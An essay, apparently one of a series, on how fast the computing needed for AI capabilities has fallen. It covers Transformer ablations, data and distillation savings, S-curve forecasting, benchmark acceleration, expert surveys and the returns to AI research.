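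Fifteen years of progress in chess software produced a larger gap. A post by syzygy (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, describes a match on the same hardware between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish. Fruit lost heavily even though it had a thousand times as much computing time.

The table sets these results beside the 44-fold fall for the image-recognition network AlexNet.

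| Result that later methods matched | Period | Fall in computation | Share still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's CORE score (Byrnes's guess) | 2019–2026 | 40-fold | 2.5% |
| AlexNet's image recognition | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 2.3% |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to 13 | 2013–2021 | 32-fold | 3% |
| Chess, Fruit 2.1 to Stockfish | 2005–2020 | Over 1,000-fold | Under 0.1% |

The first three work out to 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, and the last to at least 1.5-fold. Within a decade, these tasks needed only a few per cent of the original computation. But they are all famous targets that many people kept trying to beat, and the computation needed for less popular ones may have fallen more slowly.

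The chess results also depend on the level of play. Hippke found that Stockfish's advantage shrank on a 386, a chip older than the 486, because no program can do much on so slow a machine. At the highest levels, extra computing time improves play less and less, so an old program may need a huge multiple of a new one's computing to catch up.

### Taking the Transformer apart

Language models show the same dependence on scale, which changes how the largest estimates of progress should be interpreted. The threefold yearly gain that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions that produced this gain.

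The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributes. They replaced parts of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time. The parts included the rule for adjusting parameters, the method of marking word order and the steps that keep signals within a stable range. After each change they measured how much more training compute the model needed to reach the same error. For most parts, the model needed less than twice as much compute with the older version.

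The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. The parts of each design work well together, so replacing a single part does more damage than replacing all of them.

Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested:

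- mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token: 2-fold
- better training data: 3-fold
- better ways of splitting text into tokens: 1.6-fold

Multiplied by 7.9, these bring the total to about 76. That left a factor of 290 to explain.

Most of the efficiency gain came from the Transformer's advantage growing with scale. In experiments on models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the avoidable part of the LSTM's error fell in proportion to C^(−0.067), where C is training compute, and the Transformer's fell in proportion to C^(−0.093). Based on the fitted curves, an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP uses about 7 times as much computation as a Transformer that does equally well, and one trained with 10^22 FLOP uses about 340 times as much. The ratio nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation.

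The other large gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide training compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, but by 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7-fold at 10^23. Byrnes thinks the mistake survived for two years because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

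At the computing budgets typical of 2023, the Transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. Together they cut it by a factor of roughly 3,400, about a sixth of Ho's total. Measured in orders of magnitude, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of this combined reduction.

For a developer training with only 10^16 FLOP, these inventions would have improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold over the same period. Moore's law alone gives about a 32-fold improvement in ten years, so developers of small models gained more from better chips than from all the inventions combined.

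The totals are very uncertain because the team extrapolated from tiny models to ones that took thousands of times as much computation. If the difference between the two exponents is off by a quarter, the true figure could be anywhere from about 500 to 36,000, rather than the estimated 3,400. Researchers have also put far more effort into finding good settings for large Transformers than for large LSTMs, and with better settings the LSTM might waste less computation.

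These estimates may understate the effect of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with training compute. The studies differ on its size, with one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

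### How one invention can look like yearly progress

When a design's efficiency advantage grows with scale, efficiency can rise steadily without any further inventions. Suppose a new design needs a tenth of the computation that the old one would need for the same result, and its advantage doubles each time training runs become ten times larger. If developers make their runs ten times larger every two years, the advantage doubles every two years, even if nobody improves the design.

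| Year | Computation used by the new design | Computation the old design would need | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 10^19 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 | 20-fold |
| 4 | 10^20 | 4 × 10^21 | 40-fold |
| 6 | 10^21 | 8 × 10^22 | 80-fold |

If you compare each year's best model with the old design, efficiency improves by 41% a year, but if you compare it with the new design of year zero, efficiency doesn't improve, and both measurements are correct. Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. They find that efficiency grows by about 63% a year against the LSTM but doesn't grow against an ordinary Transformer.

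In this example, the 80-fold saving in year six is measured against a training run of the old design that nobody carried out. The 3,400-fold estimate is also measured against a hypothetical run. Matching a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have required training an LSTM with more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the training compute of GPT-4. The nanochat saving, however, is measured against the $43,000 that OpenAI actually spent on GPT-2.

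The first developers of human-level AI will already be using the Transformer or whatever has replaced it, so they cannot cut their computing 3,400-fold by switching to the Transformer. Cases in which someone actually used the original amount of computing are a better guide to how far the requirement could fall after human-level AI is first built, though they involve much simpler abilities.

### Savings from better data

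Data was the largest factor in Byrnes's breakdown, and in Patel and Han's experiments it saved more computation than better models did. The savings from data and from models were nearly independent, so developers could have had most of the benefit of the new data with a 2019 model.

GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A public copy of that collection holds about 9 billion tokens. Developers now start from a broad scrape of the web and use a trained program to select the pages most likely to improve a model's performance. A model trained on fewer useless pages needs fewer training steps to learn the same thing.

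Patel and Han warn that selecting better training text may help large models less. A large model has more capacity to spare than a small one, so it can take in a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and training on the same pages dozens of times works worse than training on a larger, less selective collection. Most of the collections they tested come from the same scrape of the web, so better selection cannot keep saving computation indefinitely.

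They also think their comparison undervalues work on models. Much of that work made very large training runs possible, for example by preventing the numbers inside the network from growing out of control. Such an improvement may save no computing at a small scale but still be essential at a large one.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, but saw signs that this was changing. Reinforcement learning had begun to work well, and large companies were adopting more substantial changes to their networks. Even here, the effects of data and algorithms are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning became practical partly because better data had produced models that sometimes got the answer right, which gave the training correct answers to reward.

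Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's answers, also saves computation. Byrnes thinks it is the main reason that the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year. One reader objected that distillation should bring a single improvement when developers first adopt it, after which small models can only improve as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that as large models improve, the small models distilled from them need fewer parameters to reach a given score. For example, a model with 40 billion parameters distilled from a newer, better model may score the same as one with 100 billion distilled from an older model.

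The first developer to reach a level of ability saves no computing this way, because it has to train the teacher as well. If the teacher takes 10^26 FLOP to train and the student takes 10^24, copying the ability takes a hundredth of the computing needed to create it.

### How much waste is left in a new method

Byrnes describes two views of what happens once researchers get a new kind of machine learning to work. In the first, which he associates with Paul Christiano, they quickly get close to the best possible efficiency for their hardware and data. In the second, they spend thousands of person-years finding a long list of improvements that together reduce the computing needed by several orders of magnitude.

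If the quick-ceiling view is right, the first human-level system will already use close to the least computing its method allows, and large savings would have to come from data, chips or a new method. If the slow-accumulation view is right, the first system will use far more computing than it needs to, and the computing required will keep falling for years.

In 2018, Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017 and a large budget, could come close to the state of the art in much of machine learning within three years. Byrnes makes a weaker claim, with an exception for entirely new methods, which may take decades to find. He expects human-level AI to come from one of those.

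Byrnes thinks the history of language models mostly supports the quick-ceiling view. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm raised computing efficiency less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. The best evidence for this is the ablations, along with Patel and Han's finding that six years of better models reduced the computing needed only 3.7-fold. He says that he is not an expert in training language models, and that they are only one example and so weak evidence about AI in general.

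Byrnes at first guessed only three- to fivefold, which some of his readers thought too low. One listed more than a dozen techniques from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, by itself halves the computing needed. Gundlach answered that these techniques fall outside the paper's scope, which ends in mid-2023. Byrnes raised his upper figure to tenfold after hearing from his critics.

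The same reader pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. It matched two families of models from 2023 on a test of common-sense reasoning while using roughly a tenth of the computation, and its published description doesn't obviously explain the difference. The reader took this as evidence that companies know many useful techniques they don't publish. Byrnes suspected that the difference came from the data, since DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books as the other developers. Nobody outside DeepMind can tell who is right, because both the techniques and the books were private.

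Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has seen such private results, and in 2025 he guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. He described a stream of inventions, most of which improved efficiency about 1.2-fold, some twofold and a very few tenfold, which is close to the slow-accumulation view. Byrnes found the fourfold figure hard to believe, since over seven years it would compound to about 16,000-fold.

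He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them cuts the share of their rated speed it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But the company would also count the new chips in its growth in computing without deducting the loss. Readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate and hadn't claimed it held for seven years. Growing research teams could have raised the rate, and Kaplan later disclosed how little computation most 2026 Claude models took, which makes a high recent rate easier to believe.

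Another objection is that Byrnes leaves out reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, because he considers them new abilities rather than savings. Yet a small model with this training can match a much larger one without it, which is a saving in the ordinary sense. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason at length improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer takes more computation. Whether the move counts against the quick-ceiling view depends on whether it improved an existing method or started a new one.

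Chess is the best evidence for the slow accumulation of improvements. The version of Stockfish that beat Fruit did not yet use a neural network. Both programs searched through possible moves and scored positions by rules that people had written. Programmers had been refining that approach for decades before Fruit appeared, yet further refinements reduced the computing it needed by more than a thousandfold. Much of Stockfish's progress came from many small changes, which its developers could test with little computing by playing games. Changes to a large language model take much more computing to test, so more improvements may remain undiscovered.

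Larger computers can also make good ideas easier to find. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, while in a small experiment a good new design can be hard to tell from a well-tuned old one. Researchers might therefore quickly exhaust the savings in computing they can find on their current hardware, then find more when the hardware improves.

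AI systems may shorten the routine testing involved in finding more efficient methods. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models, set AI agents to work on a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Over about 10,000 runs, the agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known techniques, but they rarely had new ideas and needed the records set by human contestants to keep improving. If that pattern holds more widely, AI could greatly speed up efficiency gains that once took thousands of person-years of routine testing, but not those that depend on an original idea.

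### A bound that fell after sixty years

Even a method that experts have studied for decades may not be the best possible. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies, and engineers use it in medical scanners and mobile phones. Calculating it directly takes about n² steps for n measurements. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n steps. For a million measurements, that reduces the work from a trillion steps to about 20 million, a factor of about 50,000.

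Many researchers believed that no method could take fewer than about n log n steps. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. In late November, OpenAI settled the question for the standard model of such calculations. According to Andreas Maier's December account, the minimum is about n√(log n) operations.

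The 1965 algorithm had already captured nearly all of the practical benefit, although the new result does show that, in principle, familiar methods can hide further savings. For a million measurements, √(log n) is about 4.5, so the new method could reduce the computing by a factor of at most about 4.5, assuming its steps add no overhead. The formulas leave out constant multipliers, and if the new method's multiplier were five times the old one's, it would be slower at that size. Even with no added overhead, a tenfold saving would require about 10^30 measurements.

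## How to tell where a research field stands on its progress curve

Noticing fast progress is much easier than telling how long it will last. The argument that human-level AI could need little computing assumes that AI research is on the steep middle part of an S-curve, between a slow start and a ceiling. Forecasters have proposed several ways to check this, but all of them face the same difficulty, which is that S-curves with low and high ceilings look almost identical at first.

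The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

y(t) = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

Here y₀ is the starting level, r is the early growth rate and K is the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, y is almost exactly y₀ × e^(rt), which doesn't contain K. The table shows two curves with y₀ = 1 and r = 0.5, alongside growth that has no ceiling.

| Time t | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
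|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 60 | 129 | 148 |
| 14 | 92 | 523 | 1,097 |

At t = 4 the two S-curves differ by about 6%, so a small measurement error can hide a tenfold difference in their ceilings. At t = 6 they differ by 17%, although the lower curve has reached 17% of its ceiling and the other only 2%. The difference is obvious by t = 10, but by then the lower curve has passed its steepest point, at t = 9.2. Telling the curves apart is harder in practice because forecasters also have to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a curve with a low ceiling and slightly faster growth can look like one with a high ceiling.

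### Stacked S-curves

Most fields use a succession of techniques, and when one stops improving, another may take over. Suppose a new technique arrives every two years and eventually adds 10 points to some score. Each technique's gain follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of 1.5 a year, so the middle 80% of that gain takes about three years. The total then rises by 4.8 to 5.2 points every year, which looks like a straight line on a graph.

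Suppose nobody finds a successor to the latest technique. When that technique is improving fastest, the total is rising by about 4.5 points a year, but two years later it is rising by 0.7. A long, steady trend therefore gives little warning that it is about to end. The field may also be far from its ceiling when one technique levels off.

AI benchmarks show the same pattern. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 88%. Progress on that benchmark alone followed nearly a whole S-curve in a few months. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many such curves into one scale, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

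### Why steepness depends on the scale

The "steep part" of a logistic curve can mean two different stretches, even when the formula is known exactly. The amount gained each year peaks halfway to the ceiling, while the percentage gained each year is highest at the beginning and falls from then on.

A further problem for AI is that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit stands for the same amount of ability, as Gregory Lewis describes in *General capability* (2026). A student who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call the first 50% better. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but they can't show whether one improvement is twice as large as another, which is what a claim about acceleration requires.

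Lewis's main example is a set of software tasks from the evaluation group METR, which timed people doing them. METR reports each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Lewis found that the time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of tasks completed. The table applies that rule to five imaginary models, released six months apart.

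| Model | Tasks completed | Rise relative to previous score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | – | 15 minutes |
| B | 46% | 15% | 30 minutes |
| C | 52% | 13% | 1 hour |
| D | 58% | 12% | 2 hours |
| E | 64% | 10% | 4 hours |

The score rises by 6 points each time. On a logarithmic scale, progress would appear to slow, because each rise is a smaller percentage of the previous score. The time horizon curves steeply upwards when plotted in hours, but its logarithm forms a straight line.

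Real models give equally odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. That gain of 426 minutes is larger than the total gain in minutes from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it is only about 1.3 doublings, or roughly 8 points of score by Lewis's rule.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may reflect how people work more than how AI improves. As a task gets harder, the time a person needs for it grows exponentially. A mathematics student might solve a problem in an hour that would take a layperson weeks with textbooks, yet few would say the student was hundreds of times as able. If time and difficulty are related this way, steady gains in AI's ability would appear as exponential gains in its time horizon. But employers pay for hours, so the time horizon could be closer to a measure of usefulness.

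Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, since people at least know why they care about them. But they also conflict. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment was still hard to detect in August 2026. Lewis compares this to the early history of temperature measurement, when mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different readings and no theory yet explained which was right.

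Estimates of how much computing human-level AI will need depend heavily on whether the progress curve plots efficiency or its logarithm. Suppose AI methods are now a thousand times as efficient as they were at the start, and progress is at its steepest. If efficiency itself follows a logistic curve, the ceiling is two thousand times the starting efficiency, leaving only one more doubling. If the logarithm of efficiency follows the curve, the ceiling is a million times the starting efficiency, leaving another thousandfold gain. Someone who says only that the field is on the steep part of its curve could mean either.

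### Whether progress has sped up

On a single S-curve, yearly gains grow until the halfway point and then shrink, so acceleration suggests that much of the progress is still to come. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its index rose by 6 points a year among older models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and first appeared in September 2024.

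Since then, the record on Epoch AI's scores has risen at a nearly constant rate, by 14.8 points a year from September 2024 to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and by 14.9 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This looks more like a single speedup than continuing acceleration.

Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. The trend for that week was 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend and just inside the interval. Part of the lead may come from changes in the index. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November Epoch AI listed it at 169. New benchmarks or more test results can change a model's score after its release, and Epoch AI had calculated the trend from the scores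 it held on 1 September.

On Anthropic's own index, which has a different scale, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and an unreleased model scores 186.3. Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that this jump is about as large as the one between two recent Opus models. One reader replied that it fit the existing trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of ability and checks how well each curve predicts later results. Progress had sped up on three measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other shapes did nearly as well on individual measures.

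The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to write working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones in training. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the comparison could detect acceleration but couldn't estimate how much room for progress was left.

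Lewis thinks some of the acceleration could be an artefact of the tests. METR's easiest tasks are single actions, while most of the others need many actions in a row. Suppose a model's success rate on each action improves from 95% to 98%. Its score on single-action tasks rises by only 3 percentage points, but its score on tasks that need 20 successful actions in a row rises from 36% to 67%. Steady improvement would therefore look like acceleration once models had mastered the short tasks and their scores began to depend on the long ones.

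Epoch AI's index may have the same fault. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that the new models were trained to do. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. The artefact is unlikely to explain everything, because developers did change their training methods at about that time. But if both measures have the same fault, they don't independently confirm each other.

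The acceleration is also in what the best models can do, regardless of cost. Companies spent far more on building and running models over the same period, so a faster rise on the index does not by itself mean that efficiency is improving faster.

### Researchers' estimates of how far they have come

Robin Hanson proposed asking experts what fraction of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. If a field has covered a fraction f in n years and keeps the same pace, it needs another n/f − n years. An answer of 5% in 20 years therefore implies 380 more years.

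Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson informally asked about 15 experts how much progress their field had made toward human-level AI. Their median answer implied that it would arrive 372 years after 2020, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. A larger survey in 2016, with 107 usable responses, asked machine-learning researchers about progress during their own time in their subfield. Its median was only 36 years. Much of the difference seems to come from experience, because Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their field.

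| Group | Responses | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |

Newer researchers may have overestimated the progress they had seen. Or most of the progress may have been recent, in which case researchers who had been in the field longest were averaging it with many slow years. The second explanation fits the finding that 67% of respondents in 2016 thought progress in their subfield was accelerating.

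Hanson's formula assumes a constant pace, so acceleration undermines it. Something that doubles every year and reaches its target after 20 years has covered only 3% of the distance after 15. The formula would then predict a wait of another 465 years instead of five.

One of the individual answers shows how badly this can go wrong. According to AI Impacts, the computer scientist Henry Kautz told Hanson in 2016 that language research had come 10% of the way and was speeding up. At a constant pace, the remaining 90% would have taken another 180 years. Within ten years, language models could hold a conversation, translate and write essays on almost any subject. They still lack some human language skills, but few people would now say that 180 years of work remain.

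The method also depends on the choice of subfields. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. Human-level AI might need only a few subfields, or it might need one that nobody has founded yet.

### Progress in six domains

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace's 2013 report for MIRI, uses performance records rather than expert opinion. It covers satisfiability problems (a kind of logic puzzle), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (planning problems such as scheduling) and machine learning. Better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Most improvements were small, and together they formed a fairly smooth curve from year to year.

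By this standard, AI software has recently improved unusually fast. Even the lowest of the recent central estimates for language models, 1.9-fold a year, is higher than the roughly 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than the equivalent price did for any earlier transformative technology.

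Grace's findings give good reason to doubt that a field will suddenly leap ahead, but they don't help much in locating its ceiling. Stacked S-curves produce smooth progress whether the field is young or nearly finished. Her sample may also make smooth progress look more common than it is, because long performance records exist mostly where many people have kept trying to beat the same target. A field that stalled early or was transformed by one idea may never have produced such a record.

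### How long it takes to cross the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people exaggerate the differences between human minds. The gap between an average person and Einstein is small compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, whether measured in neurons or in the amount of evolution. An AI that improved steadily might therefore take decades to approach human level and then pass from average to genius almost at once. On this view, slow progress below human level doesn't mean that superhuman performance is far away.

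Scott Alexander compares this claim with Grace's later work on games in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs took about twenty. In 1997 the best Go program could beat an 11-year-old only with a very large head start. The last part of this progress was sudden. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

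Grace attributes the wide range of human ability to harmful mutations, which keep appearing. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, however hard the machine was to design. People's abilities can therefore vary widely even though their brains are built to nearly the same plan.

Alexander considers other explanations. Chess may suit the brain so badly that weak players use very little of its power. That wouldn't explain why self-driving cars had spent years between the worst and the best human drivers, since the brain is well suited to driving. A program might also be superhuman at some parts of a task and hopeless at others, so that its average falls within the human range. Or people may be so far above other animals that there is room for enormous variation among them.

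The number of years AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how fast computing power grows. If it doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty years and 33-million-fold in fifty. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years, and a 33-million-fold increase about eleven. The half-century it took in chess is therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take to cross the human range in other work.

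Chess and Go count against the strong form of Yudkowsky's claim, since programs took decades to cross the range of human skill in both. Go also shows that a new method can cover the hardest part of that range in months. Neither game is much evidence about a ceiling, because the best human player is just one point on the curve, and chess programs kept improving long after passing it.

### Whether newcomers still find large gains

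In a young field, an outsider with a good idea may be able to beat the experts. Once researchers have found the easy ideas, further progress tends to need large teams and specialised knowledge. How often newcomers succeed may therefore indicate how much is left to discover.

The evidence from AI is mixed. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, about five months behind the trend for the best models. Kimi K2, released a year earlier, was about seven months behind. Thinking Machines, founded in 2025, released a model the same month as Kimi K3 that matched GPT-5, which was then eleven months old. However, in Epoch AI's data, all 13 reasoning models that had set a record by June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

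A newcomer catching up with the leaders is weak evidence of undiscovered ideas, because it can copy published methods and train on the answers of existing models. A newcomer failing to take the lead is also weak evidence that the ideas have run out, since it may lack the money for a large enough training run. A more informative sign is who invents the methods that everyone else adopts. Keller Jordan and a few collaborators developed Muon, an optimiser that one of Steven Byrnes's readers credited with halving the computation needed for training, and tested it in a public contest to train small models quickly. So small groups could still find ways to greatly reduce computation in 2024, though a single case is little evidence of how often this happens.

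Even in an old field, a newcomer can surpass what the experts have built. In 2016, chess programs had been better than any human for years, but more than small refinements were still possible. The next year, DeepMind trained AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match, with 28 wins and 72 draws. Critics thought the match conditions had put Stockfish at a disadvantage, but its developers later added a neural network of their own.

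### Distance to a known limit

If researchers know the best possible result, they can measure how much room for improvement is left. This works well for some quantities. For example, Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Forethought, that the energy efficiency of conventional chips can improve by only about 200-fold.

But a supposed limit may be wrong, as many researchers found in 2026 when AI-generated algorithms beat the expected minimum for the Fourier transform. It may also apply only to one way of doing the job. Landauer's limit, for example, does not apply to a computer that never erases information. Even a correct limit shows only how far a field could go, and the field can stop far short of it because nobody knows how to get closer.

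The most direct way to tell where AI stands on its progress curve would be to compare the computation that current methods need with the minimum that human-level AI needs. We can't do this yet because nobody has proved what that minimum is.

### AI and computer chess compared

In computer chess, by contrast, the best programs seem to be close to the ceiling, which is perfect play. Lewis points out that they would draw with each other endlessly from the normal starting position. Organisers of computer tournaments therefore start games from positions that already favour one side.

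| Test | AI in late 2026 | Computer chess |
|---|---|---|
| Recent acceleration | Yes since 2024, on three of four measures | No room for it in ordinary games between the best programs |
| Fraction of the way covered | The 2016 answers imply human level in about 2056, but ignore acceleration | Nearly all of it, judged by results |
| Smoothness | Fairly smooth, with one change of pace | Fairly smooth for decades |
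| Human range | Crossed in some subjects, still being crossed in paid work | Crossed by 1997 |
| Newcomers | Months behind the leaders; some useful ideas from small groups | A large gain from outside as late as 2017 |
| Known limit | None for human-level AI | Perfect play, probably close |

The two fields differ clearly on the tests for acceleration and distance to a limit. The smoothness test gives the same result for both, so it can't show where either stands. The human range test also separates them, but only by showing that chess programs surpassed people long ago.

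Where computer chess sits on its progress curve depends on what you measure. The field is on the flat part if you measure results from the normal starting position. But the computing a program needs to reach a given strength was still falling quickly not long ago. Stockfish needed 1/32 as much in 2021 as in 2013. Efficiency can therefore keep improving after performance has almost reached its ceiling. This gives some support to the expectation that the computing needed for human-level AI will keep falling after the first such system exists.

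AI is progressing fast on nearly every measure and has not visibly begun to slow. The argument that human-level AI could need little computing depends on a broader claim than this evidence supports. Progress would look the same whether the field were halfway up one tall curve or near the top of the last in a series of shorter ones. Models can also score high on one scale and fall short on another, as the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index did in Hong's tests of everyday work. A steady pace can also depend on fast-growing effort, in which case it would last only as long as the effort keeps growing.

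## Whether further gains get harder to find

AI methods have improved quickly, but the number of people working on them has grown almost as fast. The leading AI companies have increased their staff about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Progress can therefore look much less steep when plotted against effort than when plotted against time.

Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers in its first year, then 200, 400 and 800, and its methods become twice as efficient each time its total research doubles. By the end of the fourth year it has used 1,500 researcher-years, so the next doubling needs another 1,500. If the laboratory hires 800 more people, that doubling takes just under a year and progress still looks exponential. If it stays at 800, the doubling takes almost two years and the one after that almost four.

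### Measuring the returns to research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that a steady rate of improvement takes more and more research in several industries, from farming to semiconductors. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

The returns to research, r, measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If A is efficiency, R is cumulative research and c is a constant, then

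A = c × R^r

Taking logarithms of both sides shows that A grows r times as fast as R, so

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research

These are continuous growth rates, so something that doubles every year grows at 0.69 a year (the natural logarithm of 2). When yearly research has grown steadily for a long time, the cumulative total grows at the same rate, and researchers can estimate that rate from staff numbers.

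For computer chips, a doubling every two years is a growth rate of 0.35 a year, and an 18-fold rise in researchers over about 43 years is a rate of 0.067. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give similar figures for hardware in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but slowly. With r at 5, each doubling takes about 15% more research than the one before.

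AI software seems to have much lower returns. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth, giving most weight to the falling cost of running models, and gets a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold annually. Research staff has grown at a rate of 0.86 a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07, so doubling all research to date makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 91% more research than the last.

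With returns that low, progress depends heavily on hiring. If staff growth slowed to 20% a year and nothing made up for the slower hiring, efficiency growth would eventually slow to about 1.2-fold a year. A tenfold fall in the computing needed to run a given level of AI would then take about 12 years instead of two and a half.

### If AI systems do the research

AI systems might replace the missing people. As methods become more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers to look for further improvements. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month on a fixed set of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many researchers. How soon the next doubling comes depends on how many papers it takes.

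| Papers for successive doublings | Months for successive doublings | Long-run r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. When r is below 1, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster and progress accelerates, which many writers call a software intelligence explosion. Taken literally, the last row implies infinite efficiency after eight months. In practice r must fall as software approaches its limits, though Forethought's speculative estimate of 12 orders of magnitude would leave room for large gains first.

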